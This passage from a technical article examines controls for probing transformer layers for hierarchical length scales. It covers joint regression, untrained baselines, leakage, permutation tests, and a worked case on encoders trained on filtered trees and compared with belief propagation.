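Their joint regression removes the effect by predicting the vector from all the variables in the tree at once, whereas a probe predicts one variable from the vector. The regression is the additive equation described earlier. Each node Z contributes A_Z e_Z, where e_Z is its list of ones and zeros and A_Z holds the fitted coefficients, and ε is again the remainder.

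The copying tree shows why this works. Suppose the vector h has a single coordinate, equal to its token x, which is +1 or −1, and let z be the token's parent. Because x and z have correlation 0.8, a linear probe recovers 0.8² = 64% of the parent's variance from h, even though h encodes only the token. Regressing h on z alone gives a coefficient of 0.8, which again looks like a code for the parent. Regressing h on x and z together gives 1 for x and 0 for z, because z explains nothing in h that x doesn't. In general, the coefficients for Z equal those from regressing h on the part of e_Z that the other nodes don't linearly predict. This is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem.

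Cagnetta and Acevedo define the strength of a code as the variance of A_Z e_Z divided by the total variance of the vector. In layer 1, the parent's code accounts for about 98 to 99% of the vector's variance at the end of a pair, except where a larger block also ends. In layer 2, the height-2 ancestor's code accounts for 98 to 99% at the end of every other block of four. In layer 3, the height-3 ancestor's code accounts for 83 to 90% at the end of a block of eight. Above that, the pattern is less clear, and layer 3 already contains a partial code for the height-4 ancestor. These positions reflect the decoder's one-sided attention, and an encoder could distribute the codes differently.

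A linear probe can read a weak code accurately when the code occupies directions that other codes don't use. At some positions in layer 3, a probe reads the height-3 ancestor almost perfectly even though the ancestor's code accounts for less than about 10% of the vector's variance. The regression is therefore better suited to finding which scales a vector encodes than to predicting probe accuracy.

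The regression has several other limits:

- It corrects only for variables that are included. In text, where nobody has labels for every latent variable, an unlabelled scale can still pass its effect to a labelled one.
- It cannot separate a parent from its left child in a grammar where the parent simply copies that child.
- It assumes that contributions add up. In layer 4 the remainder ε makes up 30 to 50% of the variance at most positions.

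Cagnetta and Acevedo's results come from one grammar and one training run. To rule out codes that are only sampling noise, they compared estimates from 65,536 and 262,144 sentences. Noise should shrink by a factor of four, so they accepted a code only if its strength changed by less than a factor of two. This check takes little enough work that other studies could use it too.

Conditional probing doesn't require a complete set of latent variables. It measures what a layer's vector H adds to a baseline B, which differs from scoring H and B separately and subtracting. For example, suppose the probe's target is the height-2 ancestor in the copying tree, B is the token itself, and H contains only one token from the other pair. B and H each provide 0.32 bits, so subtracting their separate scores gives zero. Together they lower the cross-entropy from 0.68 to 0.48 bits, so conditional probing correctly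 measures H's added information as 0.20 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues' experiments used the word's embedding as the baseline B. When the layer and the embedding were probed separately, ELMo's advantage over the embedding in predicting coarse word classes fell from 0.20 bits at layer 1 to 0.16 at layer 2. With conditional probing it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from losing information that the embedding already had. In RoBERTa, conditioning did not change the profiles for named entities and sentiment.

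The half-block baseline suggested earlier has to encode its information in a form the probe can use. If B lists the tokens of a pair and H holds their parent, adding H will improve a linear probe even though H contains nothing from outside the pair. In the filtered tree, one can avoid this by including the true ancestor of the token's own half-block in B. Given that ancestor, the half-block's tokens provide no further information about the next ancestor up, so any gain from H has to come from tokens outside the half-block.

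### Few distinct inputs

A linear probe can sometimes read every possible function of the input, including meaningless ones. At the first position of Cagnetta and Acevedo's decoder, the vector can depend on only one token, which allows 32 different inputs. At the second position the grammar allows 256. The vectors have 768 coordinates. Suppose the layer maps N distinct inputs to vectors h₁ to h_N, and one wants a probe that outputs arbitrary numbers y₁ to y_N. The probe must satisfy

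w · h_i + b = y_i  for i = 1 to N

which is N equations in 769 unknowns. If the vectors, each with an extra coordinate equal to 1, are linearly independent, there is a solution for any choice of y. The parent, the exclusive-or of two tokens and a randomly chosen label are then all perfectly readable.

Cagnetta and Acevedo state that any one-to-one map has this effect, which is slightly too strong. Adding two token embeddings can give every pair of tokens its own vector, but the 256 sums are not linearly independent, and a linear probe still can't read an exclusive-or from them. A layer with a nonlinear step will generally make the vectors independent, even if the layer's weights are random. The probe may need large weights to use them, so a penalty on its weights can hide some of the effect.

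Holding out sequences doesn't help here, because the test sequences contain the same 256 pairs as the training sequences. One can hold out pairs instead. Each parent in the filtered tree has four possible pairs of children, so one could fit the probe on three of them and test it on the fourth. A probe that has memorised the first three has no entry for the fourth. It can succeed consistently only if the encoder gives pairs with the same parent similar vectors, and this is the structure one hopes to find. (The separate children still provide a little evidence about the parent, so the score needs an untrained encoder for comparison.)

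The simple argument about prefixes doesn't apply to an encoder, because its vector at every position can depend on the whole sequence, but the number of distinct blocks still matters. With four symbols there are 16 pairs, 256 blocks of four, 65,536 blocks of eight and about 4.3 billion blocks of 16. Even when the inputs outnumber the vector's coordinates, a random layer computes many random functions of them, and a probe can combine these to recover part of almost any label. This works much better for short blocks than for long ones, so the probe's results on a random layer can look like those from an encoder that has learned the short-range correlations and only started to learn the long-range ones.

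### An untrained encoder as baseline

One control is to run the same probes on an encoder with the same architecture but random weights. These untrained baselines can score surprisingly well, as Allen-Zhu and Li's untrained decoder did when probed for ancestors high in the parse tree. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained embeddings, and a linear probe on its output classified words by part of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer.

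This baseline can either reset every weight or keep the trained embeddings and reset only the layers above them. The first version tests what the architecture provides without training. The second tests what the trained layers add, and is usually harder to beat. A linear probe on GPT-2 with all its weights reset scored only 38.8% on word class, far below Hewitt and Liang's baseline, although the models and data also differed. For a layer profile, keeping the embeddings makes more sense because the trained and baseline profiles then start from the same point.

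Voita and Titov compared trained and randomly initialized ELMo models on seven kinds of label. For phrase type, accuracy was 75.9% on the embeddings, 77.6% on the random model's first layer and 86.4% on the trained model's first layer. The online code lengths were 1,149, 1,081 and 570 kilobits, so the random layer shortened the code by about an eighth as much as the trained one. The random model's code lengths were also nearly the same at both layers. If this holds for transformers, random weights could explain probing scores that are high across layers, but not scores that keep rising with depth.

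An untrained transformer should be probed separately as a baseline, because random weights tend to spread attention almost evenly over the sequence, giving each token roughly an average of all the others. In the copying tree, this average is good evidence about the root, so a probe might detect the longest-scale correlations in an encoder that has learned nothing. The baseline should use the same width, standardisation and choice of penalties as the trained encoder, and should be repeated with several random initialisations.

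A trained layer that only matches the untrained baseline's accuracy may still have learned something. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was much more selective on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained baseline (31.4 points against 20.6), so it probably relied less on word identity there. But if an untrained encoder reproduces a layer profile, the profile is no evidence of learning. The next section covers a stricter comparison, with an encoder trained on filtered data so that it learns the short-range rules but not the long-range ones.

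### Position and local cues

Labels often depend on position. The first sentence of a news article typically differs in content from the last, and in trees of varying shape, early tokens can have a predictable ancestor. A probe shared across positions can exploit this if the vectors encode position, as they normally do. The simplest check is a probe that receives only the position, and so learns the most common label at each position.

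Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use two stronger controls for position. They studied decoders that write out their reasoning before answering. For each vector in the reasoning, they recorded whether copying it into a run without written reasoning led to the correct answer, and trained linear probes to predict this outcome. Copying succeeded more often for vectors from earlier positions, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, which keeps the relationship between position and label but removes any other relationship between vector and label.

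Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. For the decoder LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average over 25 tasks was 0.836 with the real labels, 0.615 with random labels for each position, and 0.552 with shuffled labels. Position therefore accounted for little of the result. The probe for Qwen 2.5 7B failed the control on one task, causal judgements, where it scored 0.524, slightly below its random-label control.

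Shuffling within positions can be applied directly to length scales. One exchanges the ancestors at a given position between sequences and refits the probe. For text, it also makes sense to shuffle among documents of similar length, because length can indicate their type.

To control for local cues, one trains a classifier on only the tokens within some distance of the probed position and widens this window step by step. This window baseline gives a curve of scores across window sizes instead of a score for just one, which helps when nobody knows in advance how far the relevant cues extend.

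Like any floor estimated with a classifier, this baseline may be too low. To avoid this problem, one can replace everything outside the window with text from another document, run the encoder on the altered input, and fit a new probe to the result. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the window. However, the altered text is unlike anything in the encoder's training data, so a low score could mean that the encoder handles such input badly, as well as that information is missing. The cautious choice is to compute both baselines and use the higher score.

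### Leakage between training and test data

Tokens in the same block have the same long-range label, so a random split of tokens puts test tokens' labels into the training set. With 80% of tokens used for training, a test token in a block of four has at least one of the other three tokens in the training set 99.2% of the time. For longer blocks, this is practically certain.

Leakage is harmful only if the probe can recognise tokens from the same sequence, which deeper layers often make possible. Suppose a dataset has 500 documents of 512 tokens each, and mixing has given the vectors of each document a common component. The dataset has 256,000 vectors but only 500 topic labels, so the equations from the discussion of few distinct inputs apply to documents. With 768 coordinates, a linear probe can fit any assignment of labels to the 500 common components, and it will correctly classify held-out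 tokens from those documents even if their topics were drawn at random.

The effect of leakage grows with the length of the block, and it grows with depth as long as mixing makes the tokens of a sequence more alike. Long scales would then appear to become readable in deep layers, which is the result researchers are looking for in such studies, so leakage is probably the most dangerous fault on the list. It is also the easiest to prevent, by keeping all the tokens of a sequence on the same side of the split. Mehrafarin and Konstas did the equivalent by keeping all the vectors from one question in the same fold, because vectors from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

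In natural data, the right unit for splitting into training and test sets may be larger than a sequence. Two passages from one book have the same author, subject and vocabulary, and a news report may appear in a corpus several times with small changes. To check for leakage, one can shuffle the labels among whole documents while keeping the split unchanged. If the probe still scores above chance on the test set, information is leaking between the two sets.

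### Uncertainty across sequences and training runs

Correlated tokens also make standard errors too small. Suppose a probe is right 85% of the time on 1,000 test sequences of 16 tokens. Treating the 16,000 predictions as independent gives a standard error of 0.0028. If correctness has a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between any two tokens in the same sequence, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (16 − 1)ρ = 8.5, and the standard error becomes 0.0082. A difference of one percentage point between layers can appear statistically significant with the first standard error but not with the second. Resampling whole sequences, with all their tokens, gives a correct interval without an estimate of ρ. To compare two layers, one should calculate their difference on the same sequences in each resample.

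Such an interval describes one trained probe on one encoder, and refitting the probe can change the result. In Voita and Titov's experiments, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second with one random seed for the probe (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% to 97.48%). The ranking by code length was the same for all five seeds.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examined significance tests for entire layer profiles. Its probes had to distinguish texts that a decoder had seen in training from similar texts that it had not. Probes can also separate the two groups by topic or style, so Braun asked whether the profile had a shape that these differences could not explain. In simulations where surface differences became easier to read with depth, a test that assumed a flat profile reported a false effect 72% of the time. The assumption is also unrealistic for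 trained decoders, whose baseline profiles ranged over 29.1 percentage points in one comparison. A study of length scales should therefore use the profile of a control, such as an untrained encoder, as its baseline rather than assuming a flat one.

Braun also found that resampling test items while keeping the fitted probe fixed gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted the probe. A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the labels, refits the probe and recalculates the statistic. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a result at least as large as the real one. For length scales, one should exchange labels between whole sequences to preserve the correlations between scales.

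Even this test left out the uncertainty in the baseline profile, which it treated as known exactly. When Braun re-estimated the baseline with different splits of the data, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation results. Including this uncertainty raised the study's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The study has little to do with length scales, but the same problem arises whenever one subtracts a control profile from a real one.

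None of these tests covers variation between encoders. An encoder trained from a different random initialization may arrange the same information in different layers, so a claim about an architecture or a training method needs several training runs. With artificial data, such a claim also needs several randomly drawn grammars. Five encoders give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.24 standard deviations around their mean, which is wide but far better than no estimate.

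### Controls and the claims they protect

| Possible false cause | Typical symptom | Control | Claim protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe memorises words or blocks | Random labels score almost as well as real ones | Control task, decoy grammar, description length | The vectors have structure related to the label |
| Short-scale information predicts the long-scale label | Scores decline smoothly with height and stay near the floor | Joint regression, conditional probing | The vector holds information specific to the longer scale |
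| There are few distinct inputs | Every function of a short prefix or block is readable | Held-out pairs or blocks | The encoder groups inputs that have the same label |
| The architecture suffices | A random encoder has a similar profile | Untrained encoder, with and without trained embeddings | Training produced the pattern |
| Position predicts the label | Shuffling labels within each position barely lowers the score | Position-only probe, within-position shuffling | The score depends on the content of the sequence |
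| Local cues predict the label | A few neighbouring tokens give the same score | Window baselines of increasing width | The vector combines information from a longer stretch |
| Training and test tokens come from the same sequence | Labels shuffled among documents still score above chance | Split by sequence or document | The probe generalises to new sequences |
| The difference is due to chance | The order of the layers changes with the seed or the split | Resampling of whole sequences, permutation with refitting, several encoders | The difference between layers or scales is repeatable |

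## A worked case: a four-layer encoder trained on filtered trees

Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared their small encoders' outputs with exact inference, mapped the attention weights, and probed the vectors for ancestors at every height. Together, the results are good evidence that successive layers gather information from increasingly long blocks of tokens, but weaker evidence that the encoders do this by running belief propagation.

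### The encoder and its training

Each sequence has 16 tokens, drawn from four symbols, and comes from a tree of depth 4. The encoder has four layers, one for each level of the tree, with a single attention head per layer and vectors of 128 coordinates. Each feed-forward step has a hidden layer of 2,048 units, so the feed-forward steps hold about nine tenths of the encoder's roughly 2.3 million weights. These steps are large for such short sequences and can store sizeable lookup tables. Every layer ends with a normalisation, which gives the vectors from different layers a similar size and so removes most of the scaling problem described earlier.

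The researchers trained separate encoders to classify roots and to predict masked tokens, hiding one token at a random position in each sequence for the second task. Masked-token training took about 1,000 passes through the data, compared with about ten for root classification. It also required more sequences, because the encoder gets no label with information about the top of the tree. The masked-token learning curves come from 131,072 training sequences, or 0.003% of the 4.3 billion possible ones, so memorization can't explain good performance on new sequences.

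All the main results come from one random rule table. Root classification gave similar results on three other tables, although some were clearly harder to learn. Garnier-Brun and colleagues report that the findings from their other experiments also hold across tables.

### Outputs compared with exact inference

With enough data, the root classifiers reached 100% accuracy on unfiltered sequences. The masked-token encoders reached the accuracy of belief propagation, which is below 100% because the branching is random. Root classifiers trained at filter level k and tested on unfiltered sequences matched the accuracy of belief propagation that assumes filter level k. Likewise, encoders trained on unfiltered data and tested on filtered data matched belief propagation that assumes unfiltered data. Belief propagation is not optimal in these mismatched tests, so the encoders being good at the task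 can't explain the match. Their accuracy was as far below optimal as one would expect from a predictor fitted to the wrong rules.

The encoders' full probabilities also came close to the exact ones. A flexible, well-trained network should approach the true probabilities on typical data, because they minimize average cross-entropy. This holds even when the training labels are single symbols rather than probabilities, so the result is less surprising for ambiguous inputs than the researchers suggest. Sequences with every token drawn uniformly at random are a harder test, since most are very unlike the training data. On these, the masked-token encoder's probabilities still correlated strongly with the exact ones, but with more scatter.

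None of this identifies the algorithm, because any other way of computing the same probabilities would pass the same tests. Garnier-Brun and colleagues write in a preprint version of the abstract that encoders "can implement" belief propagation. In the version published in 2025, they write that encoders "can approximate" exact inference, which fits the evidence better.

The outputs also show the order in which the encoder learned the scales. During masked-token training on unfiltered data, the researchers repeatedly compared its predictions with those of belief propagation at each filter level. The predictions were first closest to the version for k = 4, which uses only each token's relation to the root. They then moved towards the versions for smaller k, which include correlations over increasingly long blocks, and ended at the full version. Accuracy rose in steps separated by plateaus.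 In root classification, accuracy on heavily filtered test sequences rose at first and later fell, because the encoder had learned long-range rules that those sequences don't follow.

The encoder learns short scales first, which agrees with Cagnetta and Wyart's argument that weaker correlations take more data to distinguish from sampling noise. But an encoder's layers need not process the scales in the order it learns them. It could learn the long-range rules last and still apply them in its second layer.

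### Attention maps

To see what each layer does, Garnier-Brun and colleagues averaged the attention weights over 10,000 sequences for encoders trained on masked tokens at each of the five filter levels. At k = 3, where only pairs are strongly correlated, tokens attended mainly to their immediate neighbours. As the filtering decreased, blocks appeared in the attention maps and grew to about 2^(4−k) tokens. At k = 0 and k = 1, the four layers formed a clear hierarchy, with attention inside small blocks in the lower layers and across larger blocks in the higher ones. The maps for these two filter levels look alike, which the researchers consider natural because the two trees have the same shape and differ only in the probabilities at the top. With heavier filtering, most attention layers seemed unused.

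At k = 4 the attention weights were nearly uniform. The researchers explain that the encoder has no need to combine tokens here before the readout. That holds for root classification, where the readout receives all the vectors, but it can't be quite right for masked tokens. The masked token still depends on the root, and the other 15 tokens are the only evidence about the root. Since the readout receives a single vector, the encoder has to combine that evidence first, and an even average is a sensible way to do it. The encoder trained on the simplest data therefore has the furthest-reaching attention, but an even average preserves little of the tokens' arrangement, on which the ancestors depend. So one can't infer the length scale of what a layer has computed from how far its attention extends.

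Averaging over sequences also hides any attention that depends on the symbols, and you can't tell from the attention weights what information the attended vectors held. Encoders trained on root classification also had blocks in their attention maps, but their layers didn't have clearly separate roles.

### Belief propagation in four layers

For a masked token, belief propagation normally sends messages up to the root and back down, which takes eight steps in this tree, but the encoder has only four layers. Zhao and colleagues' construction for the inside-outside algorithm would need 32 layers for 16 tokens, and one head for every hidden symbol. Garnier-Brun and colleagues describe a set of weights that implements belief propagation in four layers with one head per layer.

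In their construction, each token's vector holds four things:

- the upward message of the token's ancestor at the current height (four numbers)
- the upward message of that ancestor's sibling (four more)
- a 4 × 4 table used for the downward part
- the token's path from the root, as four left-or-right signs

That makes 28 numbers, so 128 coordinates leave plenty of room.

The attention in layer m depends only on the paths. Large weights in the queries and keys make the softmax select the tokens of the sibling block, which has 2^(m−1) tokens, and the token receives the average of their messages. Without masking these messages are all identical, so averaging them changes nothing. The feed-forward step then combines the token's own message with its sibling's to get the message of the next ancestor up. This requires products, which one can build from squares,

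xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

and a feed-forward step can approximate a square with short straight-line pieces.

The downward part is cleverer. Let s_m be the sibling message that arrives in layer m. If the token's path turns left at height m, define the matrix

T_m(a, b) = Σ_c M_abc s_m(c)

It links symbol a at height m to symbol b one step lower on the path, taking into account the evidence from the sibling block. (For a right turn, b and c change places in M.) The probabilities for the masked token are then proportional to

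p₀ T₄ T₃ T₂ T₁

Ordinary belief propagation multiplies from the left, starting at the root, so it can't begin until it has T₄, which depends on a message that arrives only in the last layer. The construction in effect multiplies from the right. It has T₁ after the first layer, T₂T₁ after the second and so on, and the result is the same because matrix products can be grouped either way. This takes more memory, since each token has to store a table of 16 numbers, while an ordinary message has four.

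Under this construction, the ancestor at height m should become readable to a probe from every token's vector after layer m. The construction also resembles the attention maps at k = 0, where higher layers attend across larger blocks.

However, the scheme proves only that suitable weights exist. The researchers kept position and content in separate coordinates to make it easy to follow, but nothing forces a trained encoder to do the same, because training rewards the right output however the encoder produces it. The researchers say that the scheme isn't an exact explanation of the trained encoders.

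The match between layers and levels may partly reflect the choice of a four-layer encoder. In the paper's own root classification results, three-layer encoders learned the task almost as efficiently as four-layer ones, and only single-layer encoders needed far more data. One layer might move up two levels at once, since a feed-forward step with 2,048 hidden units could plausibly store the ancestor of each of the 256 possible blocks of four.

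Work on decoders supports the same conclusion. Doshi and colleagues trained decoders on pairs of artificial languages that share the upper rules of a tree. They compared the decoders' vectors with two exact algorithms for predicting the next token. One makes a full upward and downward pass, taking seven steps in a tree of depth 4. The other takes five steps because it collapses the downward pass into a single final update, a shortcut they credit to a 2026 paper by Zhou and co-workers. Trained decoders resembled one or the other, depending on the amount of data and on how often sentences mixed the two languages. Extra layers stretched the same profile over a greater depth. If training can arrive at different exact algorithms for the same kind of data, a model's agreement with the exact probabilities is weak evidence that it uses any particular one.

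### Reading ancestors from single tokens

For the probing experiment, Garnier-Brun and colleagues froze the encoder they had trained on masked tokens from unfiltered sequences. They used one probe for each combination of encoder layer and ancestor height. Each probe was a network with one hidden layer of 64 units that predicted a token's ancestor from that token's vector alone. They trained the probes for 100 passes through the 16,384 labelled sequences.

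As the construction predicts, probes on each layer were accurate for ancestors up to the height that matches the layer and less accurate above it. A probe on the first layer, for example, could identify a token's parent but did worse on the ancestor of a block of four tokens. Probes on the last layer were accurate all the way to the root.

Whether a score is high depends on the floor, the best accuracy possible from half a block. In the unfiltered tree, half a block determines its own top symbol exactly, so guessing the ancestor of the whole block from that half is the same problem as guessing a parent from one child. A given left child appears in four of the 16 possible pairs, and in a random rule table the most common parent accounts for 1.97 of those four on average. If all parents and pairs were equally likely, the best guess would be right 49% of the time. The unequal probabilities in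 the real rule tables raise this somewhat. The ceiling is 100%, so the gap is about 50 percentage points, compared with about six in the copying tree. With a gap this wide, sampling error is a minor concern, and a score near the ceiling can only come from a vector that holds information from both halves of the block.

The drop in probe accuracy above the matching height suggests that a vector from layer 2 still lacks much of the information from the neighbouring block of four. A probe with 64 hidden units can easily learn a table that gives the parent for each of 16 pairs. If the vector held the top symbols of both blocks in a usable form, the probe could look up the height-3 ancestor by itself.

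The same flexibility makes the high scores harder to interpret. As in the exclusive-or example, a probe that predicts the height-2 ancestor from layer 2 may be doing the last lookup itself. The profile could therefore overstate what the encoder has computed by about one level. A linear probe on the same vectors would have helped settle this, but the study includes none for single tokens.

One other experiment comes close to a linear test. The researchers froze an encoder trained on masked tokens and trained only a readout to predict the root. This took far fewer labelled sequences than training a root classifier from scratch. If the readout was the linear one they used elsewhere for root classification, the root must be linearly readable from the 16 final vectors together, though not necessarily from any one of them.

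### Could the probes have memorised the labels?

Each probe has 8,516 parameters: 128 × 64 + 64 weights and biases in its first layer and 64 × 4 + 4 in its second. It trains on 262,144 labelled vectors, or about 31 per parameter. For the root, this ratio overstates the amount of independent data, because the 16 tokens of a sequence share one label, so there are only about two independent labels per parameter.

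The number of distinct inputs matters more. The embedding layer has only 64, one for each combination of four symbols and 16 positions, in a space of 128 dimensions. A linear probe still couldn't fit arbitrary labels to them because, as with sums of two token embeddings, the vectors span too few dimensions, in this case at most 19. A network with 64 hidden units could probably learn a separate answer for nearly every combination, even if the labels were random. This does no harm on the real labels, because the best such answers are by definition the one-token floor. A nonlinear probe on the embeddings is therefore a convenient way to measure that floor.

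Higher up, the number of inputs grows quickly.

| Height of ancestor | Tokens in block | Possible blocks | Blocks × positions | Training vectors per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 4 | 256 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 65,536 | about 1 million | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.3 billion | about 69 billion | almost none |

At heights 1 and 2, nearly every block appears many times in the probe's training data, so a high test score could come from either a general rule or a memorised table. The study's most convincing evidence comes from height 4, the longest scale, where memorising is impossible. A probe of this size is also very unlikely to have learned to work up from 16 raw tokens through four levels of rules, so the encoder must have done most of that computation.

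### The paper's own checks

Garnier-Brun and colleagues considered the possibility that the probes had reconstructed the ancestors by themselves and that the order across layers was an artefact. They first answer that the probes had the same size and training data at every layer but still differed in accuracy. This is a fair point, because a probe that reconstructed the ancestors by itself would be equally accurate at every layer. But the comparison doesn't show what differs between the layers. Probes could be more accurate on deeper layers because those layers contain more of the sequence, or because repeated nonlinear steps have put the same content into a form that is easier for a small network to use.

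Their second answer is the experiment described earlier, which trained probes on only the first and last tokens and tested them at every position. The first token and all its ancestors are left children, while the last token's path always turns right. The second token is a right child in a left-hand pair, a combination that neither training position has. To work out ancestors from their children, a probe would need information about which child came first at each level, and training on these two positions doesn't provide that for mixed paths. The probe would not need this information if it were reading an ancestor that the encoder had already computed. The probes lost some accuracy but the order across layers stayed the same, which suggests that the encoder had computed a good part of the answer.

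The third check is the best control in the study. The researchers trained more encoders to predict masked tokens in filtered sequences, then probed their last layers for the ancestors of unfiltered sequences. These encoders have the same architecture and task as the main one, and their training data lack only the branching rules above depth k. The probes accurately recovered ancestors only up to height 4 − k.

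| Filter level in training | Strongly correlated block | Attention maps | Highest ancestor recovered accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 tokens | Clear hierarchy across layers | Height 4 (the root) |
| 1 | 8 tokens | Much like those at k = 0 | Height 3 |
| 2 | 4 tokens | Blocks of up to about 4 | Height 2 |
| 3 | 2 tokens | Mainly immediate neighbours | Height 1 |
| 4 | 1 token | Nearly uniform | None |

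So the encoder has to learn the long-range rules from its data, since neither the architecture nor the probe is enough to produce the high ancestors. With k between 1 and 3, the probes did well on the low ancestors of the same unfiltered sequences, which suggests that the result isn't explained by such sequences being unfamiliar to an encoder trained on filtered ones.

An important gap in the control is that it covers only the last layer. It shows that training data determine which scales the encoder ends up representing, but not whether the order across the earlier layers is learned. Running the same probes on all four layers of the filtered encoders would have taken little extra work. For k = 2, the profiles for heights 1 and 2 would probably rise as before, while those for heights 3 and 4 would stay low throughout.

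*Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, uses the filtered trees to evaluate a transformer that learns to remove noise from corrupted sequences. Exact denoisers for filtered trees resolve only some of the scales, so comparing the network with these denoisers helps show which scales it has captured.

### Controls that are missing

The study has no untrained encoder and no random-label task, but the filtered encoders partly make up for this. The encoder trained at k = 4 has nearly uniform attention, much as one would expect from random weights, and probes on its last layer could not accurately recover any ancestor. It is a reasonable stand-in for an untrained baseline, though training may have discarded information that random layers would have kept. The failures at high ancestors also limit how much the probe could be computing by itself, which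 a decoy grammar would test. Neither substitute covers layers 1 to 3, where the short scales first appear. This gap matters because a random layer is most likely to do well on short blocks. An untrained encoder with the same probes at every layer would be the most valuable addition.

The study also doesn't intervene on the ancestors represented inside the network, so it leaves open whether the encoder uses the ancestors that the probes read. The attention maps and outputs are consistent with the encoder using them. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) intervened in this way on much smaller models, two-layer decoders with 4,051 parameters. Their data consist of groups of three symbols in random order, a parent and two children that each match it with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. When they altered the model's internal estimate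 of the parent, its predictions for the related symbols shifted as Bayes's rule prescribes. In the filtered tree, one could replace the height-1 ancestor represented in one pair's vectors and check whether the prediction for a masked token in the neighbouring pair changes as belief propagation predicts.

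## Comparing scores across layers

Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that probes on each layer of the filtered-tree encoder were accurate up to the matching ancestor height and less accurate above it, so it is fairly clear at which layer each scale becomes readable. Most layer profiles have no such step; they rise quickly, flatten out and perhaps dip at the end. Researchers usually reduce such a profile to a single layer number before comparing labels, and that number depends heavily on the method they use to reduce it.

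### Ways to summarise a profile

Let S(ℓ) be the score of a probe on layer ℓ, where layer 0 is the embeddings and L is the last layer. Common summaries are:

- The peak layer is the one with the highest score.
- The threshold layer is the first whose score comes within a set margin of the ceiling.
- The gain per layer is Δ(ℓ) = S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1). The profile rises most steeply at the layer with the largest gain.
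- The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by gain.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) introduced the expected layer in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*:

E = Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Both sums run from layer 1 to L. If every test example switched from wrong to right at some layer and then stayed right, E would be the average layer at which they switched. E leaves out the examples that the probe gets right from the embeddings and those it never gets right.

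Tenney and colleagues use cumulative probes. The probe for layer ℓ takes as its input a weighted average of layers 0 to ℓ, with weights learned together with the rest of the probe. Its score therefore rarely falls as ℓ grows, although extra layers can cause some overfitting. Tenney and colleagues also report a centre of gravity, Σ ℓ s(ℓ), where s(ℓ) is the weight that a probe with access to every layer gives to layer ℓ.

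Here is an invented profile for an eight-layer encoder and a label with a ceiling of 0.90.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gain | – | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The largest gain is at layer 1, the first score within 0.05 of the ceiling is at layer 4, and the peak is at layer 7. The expected layer is 0.62/0.36, or about 1.7. With cumulative probes, the last score would probably stay at 0.88 because the probe could still use layer 7. The expected layer would then be 0.78/0.38, or about 2.1.

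So a dip of two points at the very end moves the expected layer by a third of a layer. Rearranging the formula shows why:

E = L − Σ (S(ℓ) − S(0)) / (S(L) − S(0))

where the sum now runs from layer 1 to L − 1. The last layer's score is in the denominator of every term, so noise there affects the whole result. If the last layer does hardly better than the embeddings, E can even fall outside the network.

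The peak is fragile because layers 5 to 8 score within 0.02 of each other, and with 1,000 independent test examples each score has a standard error of about 0.01. Another test set could easily put the peak at layer 6. The threshold layer is less sensitive to small differences at the top, but finding it requires a known ceiling, and some profiles never get close enough to the ceiling to have a threshold layer. For natural data, Batra and colleagues use the earliest layer within 0.01 of the best score, which here is layer 6. Such a layer always exists, even when the best score is barely above the floor.

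For length scales, the threshold layer seems the best single number when the ceiling is known, because it comes closest to showing which layer first has nearly all the readable information about a block. But it's safer to publish the whole profile too.

### Floors and ceilings on the axis

Raw accuracies for different scales shouldn't share an axis. Take the copying tree, where the ancestor at height 2 has a floor of 0.820 and a ceiling of 0.878, and the ancestor at height 4 has a floor of 0.791 and a ceiling of 0.854. Suppose a layer scores 0.860 for height 2 and 0.840 for height 4. On a shared axis the layer looks better at the shorter scale. Now rescale each score to its share of the gap:

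R(ℓ) = (S(ℓ) − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This gives 0.69 for height 2 and 0.78 for height 4, so the order reverses. The ancestor at height 1 can't go on this axis because its floor and ceiling are equal.

The threshold layer needs the same treatment. For height 2, a margin of 0.05 below the ceiling would accept a score of 0.828, which a vector could reach with almost no information from beyond one pair of tokens. A margin of a tenth of the gap would require 0.872. In the filtered tree, the gap is about 0.5, so a fixed margin of 0.05 is about a tenth of it.

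Rescaling also magnifies noise, and the result depends on whether one rescales accuracy or cross-entropy. For height 2, a vector that holds one token from each pair scores zero on rescaled accuracy but about halfway up the scale on rescaled cross-entropy.

The expected layer is already rescaled, because it divides by the profile's own total gain, so it doesn't show how much the score rose. A label whose score goes from 0.50 to 0.51 can have the same expected layer as one whose score goes from 0.50 to 0.90. Word class in BERT is a mild case. Tenney and colleagues' probes got 89% of the tags right at layer 0, so its expected layer describes a gain of less than 11 percentage points.

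### What a layer adds and what it inherits

Residual connections carry the output of early layers upward, so a high score at layer 9 may reflect a computation in layer 3. The increase in score from one layer to the next is better evidence of what the later layer computed. It isn't conclusive, since a layer can also raise the score by cancelling something that interfered with the probe.

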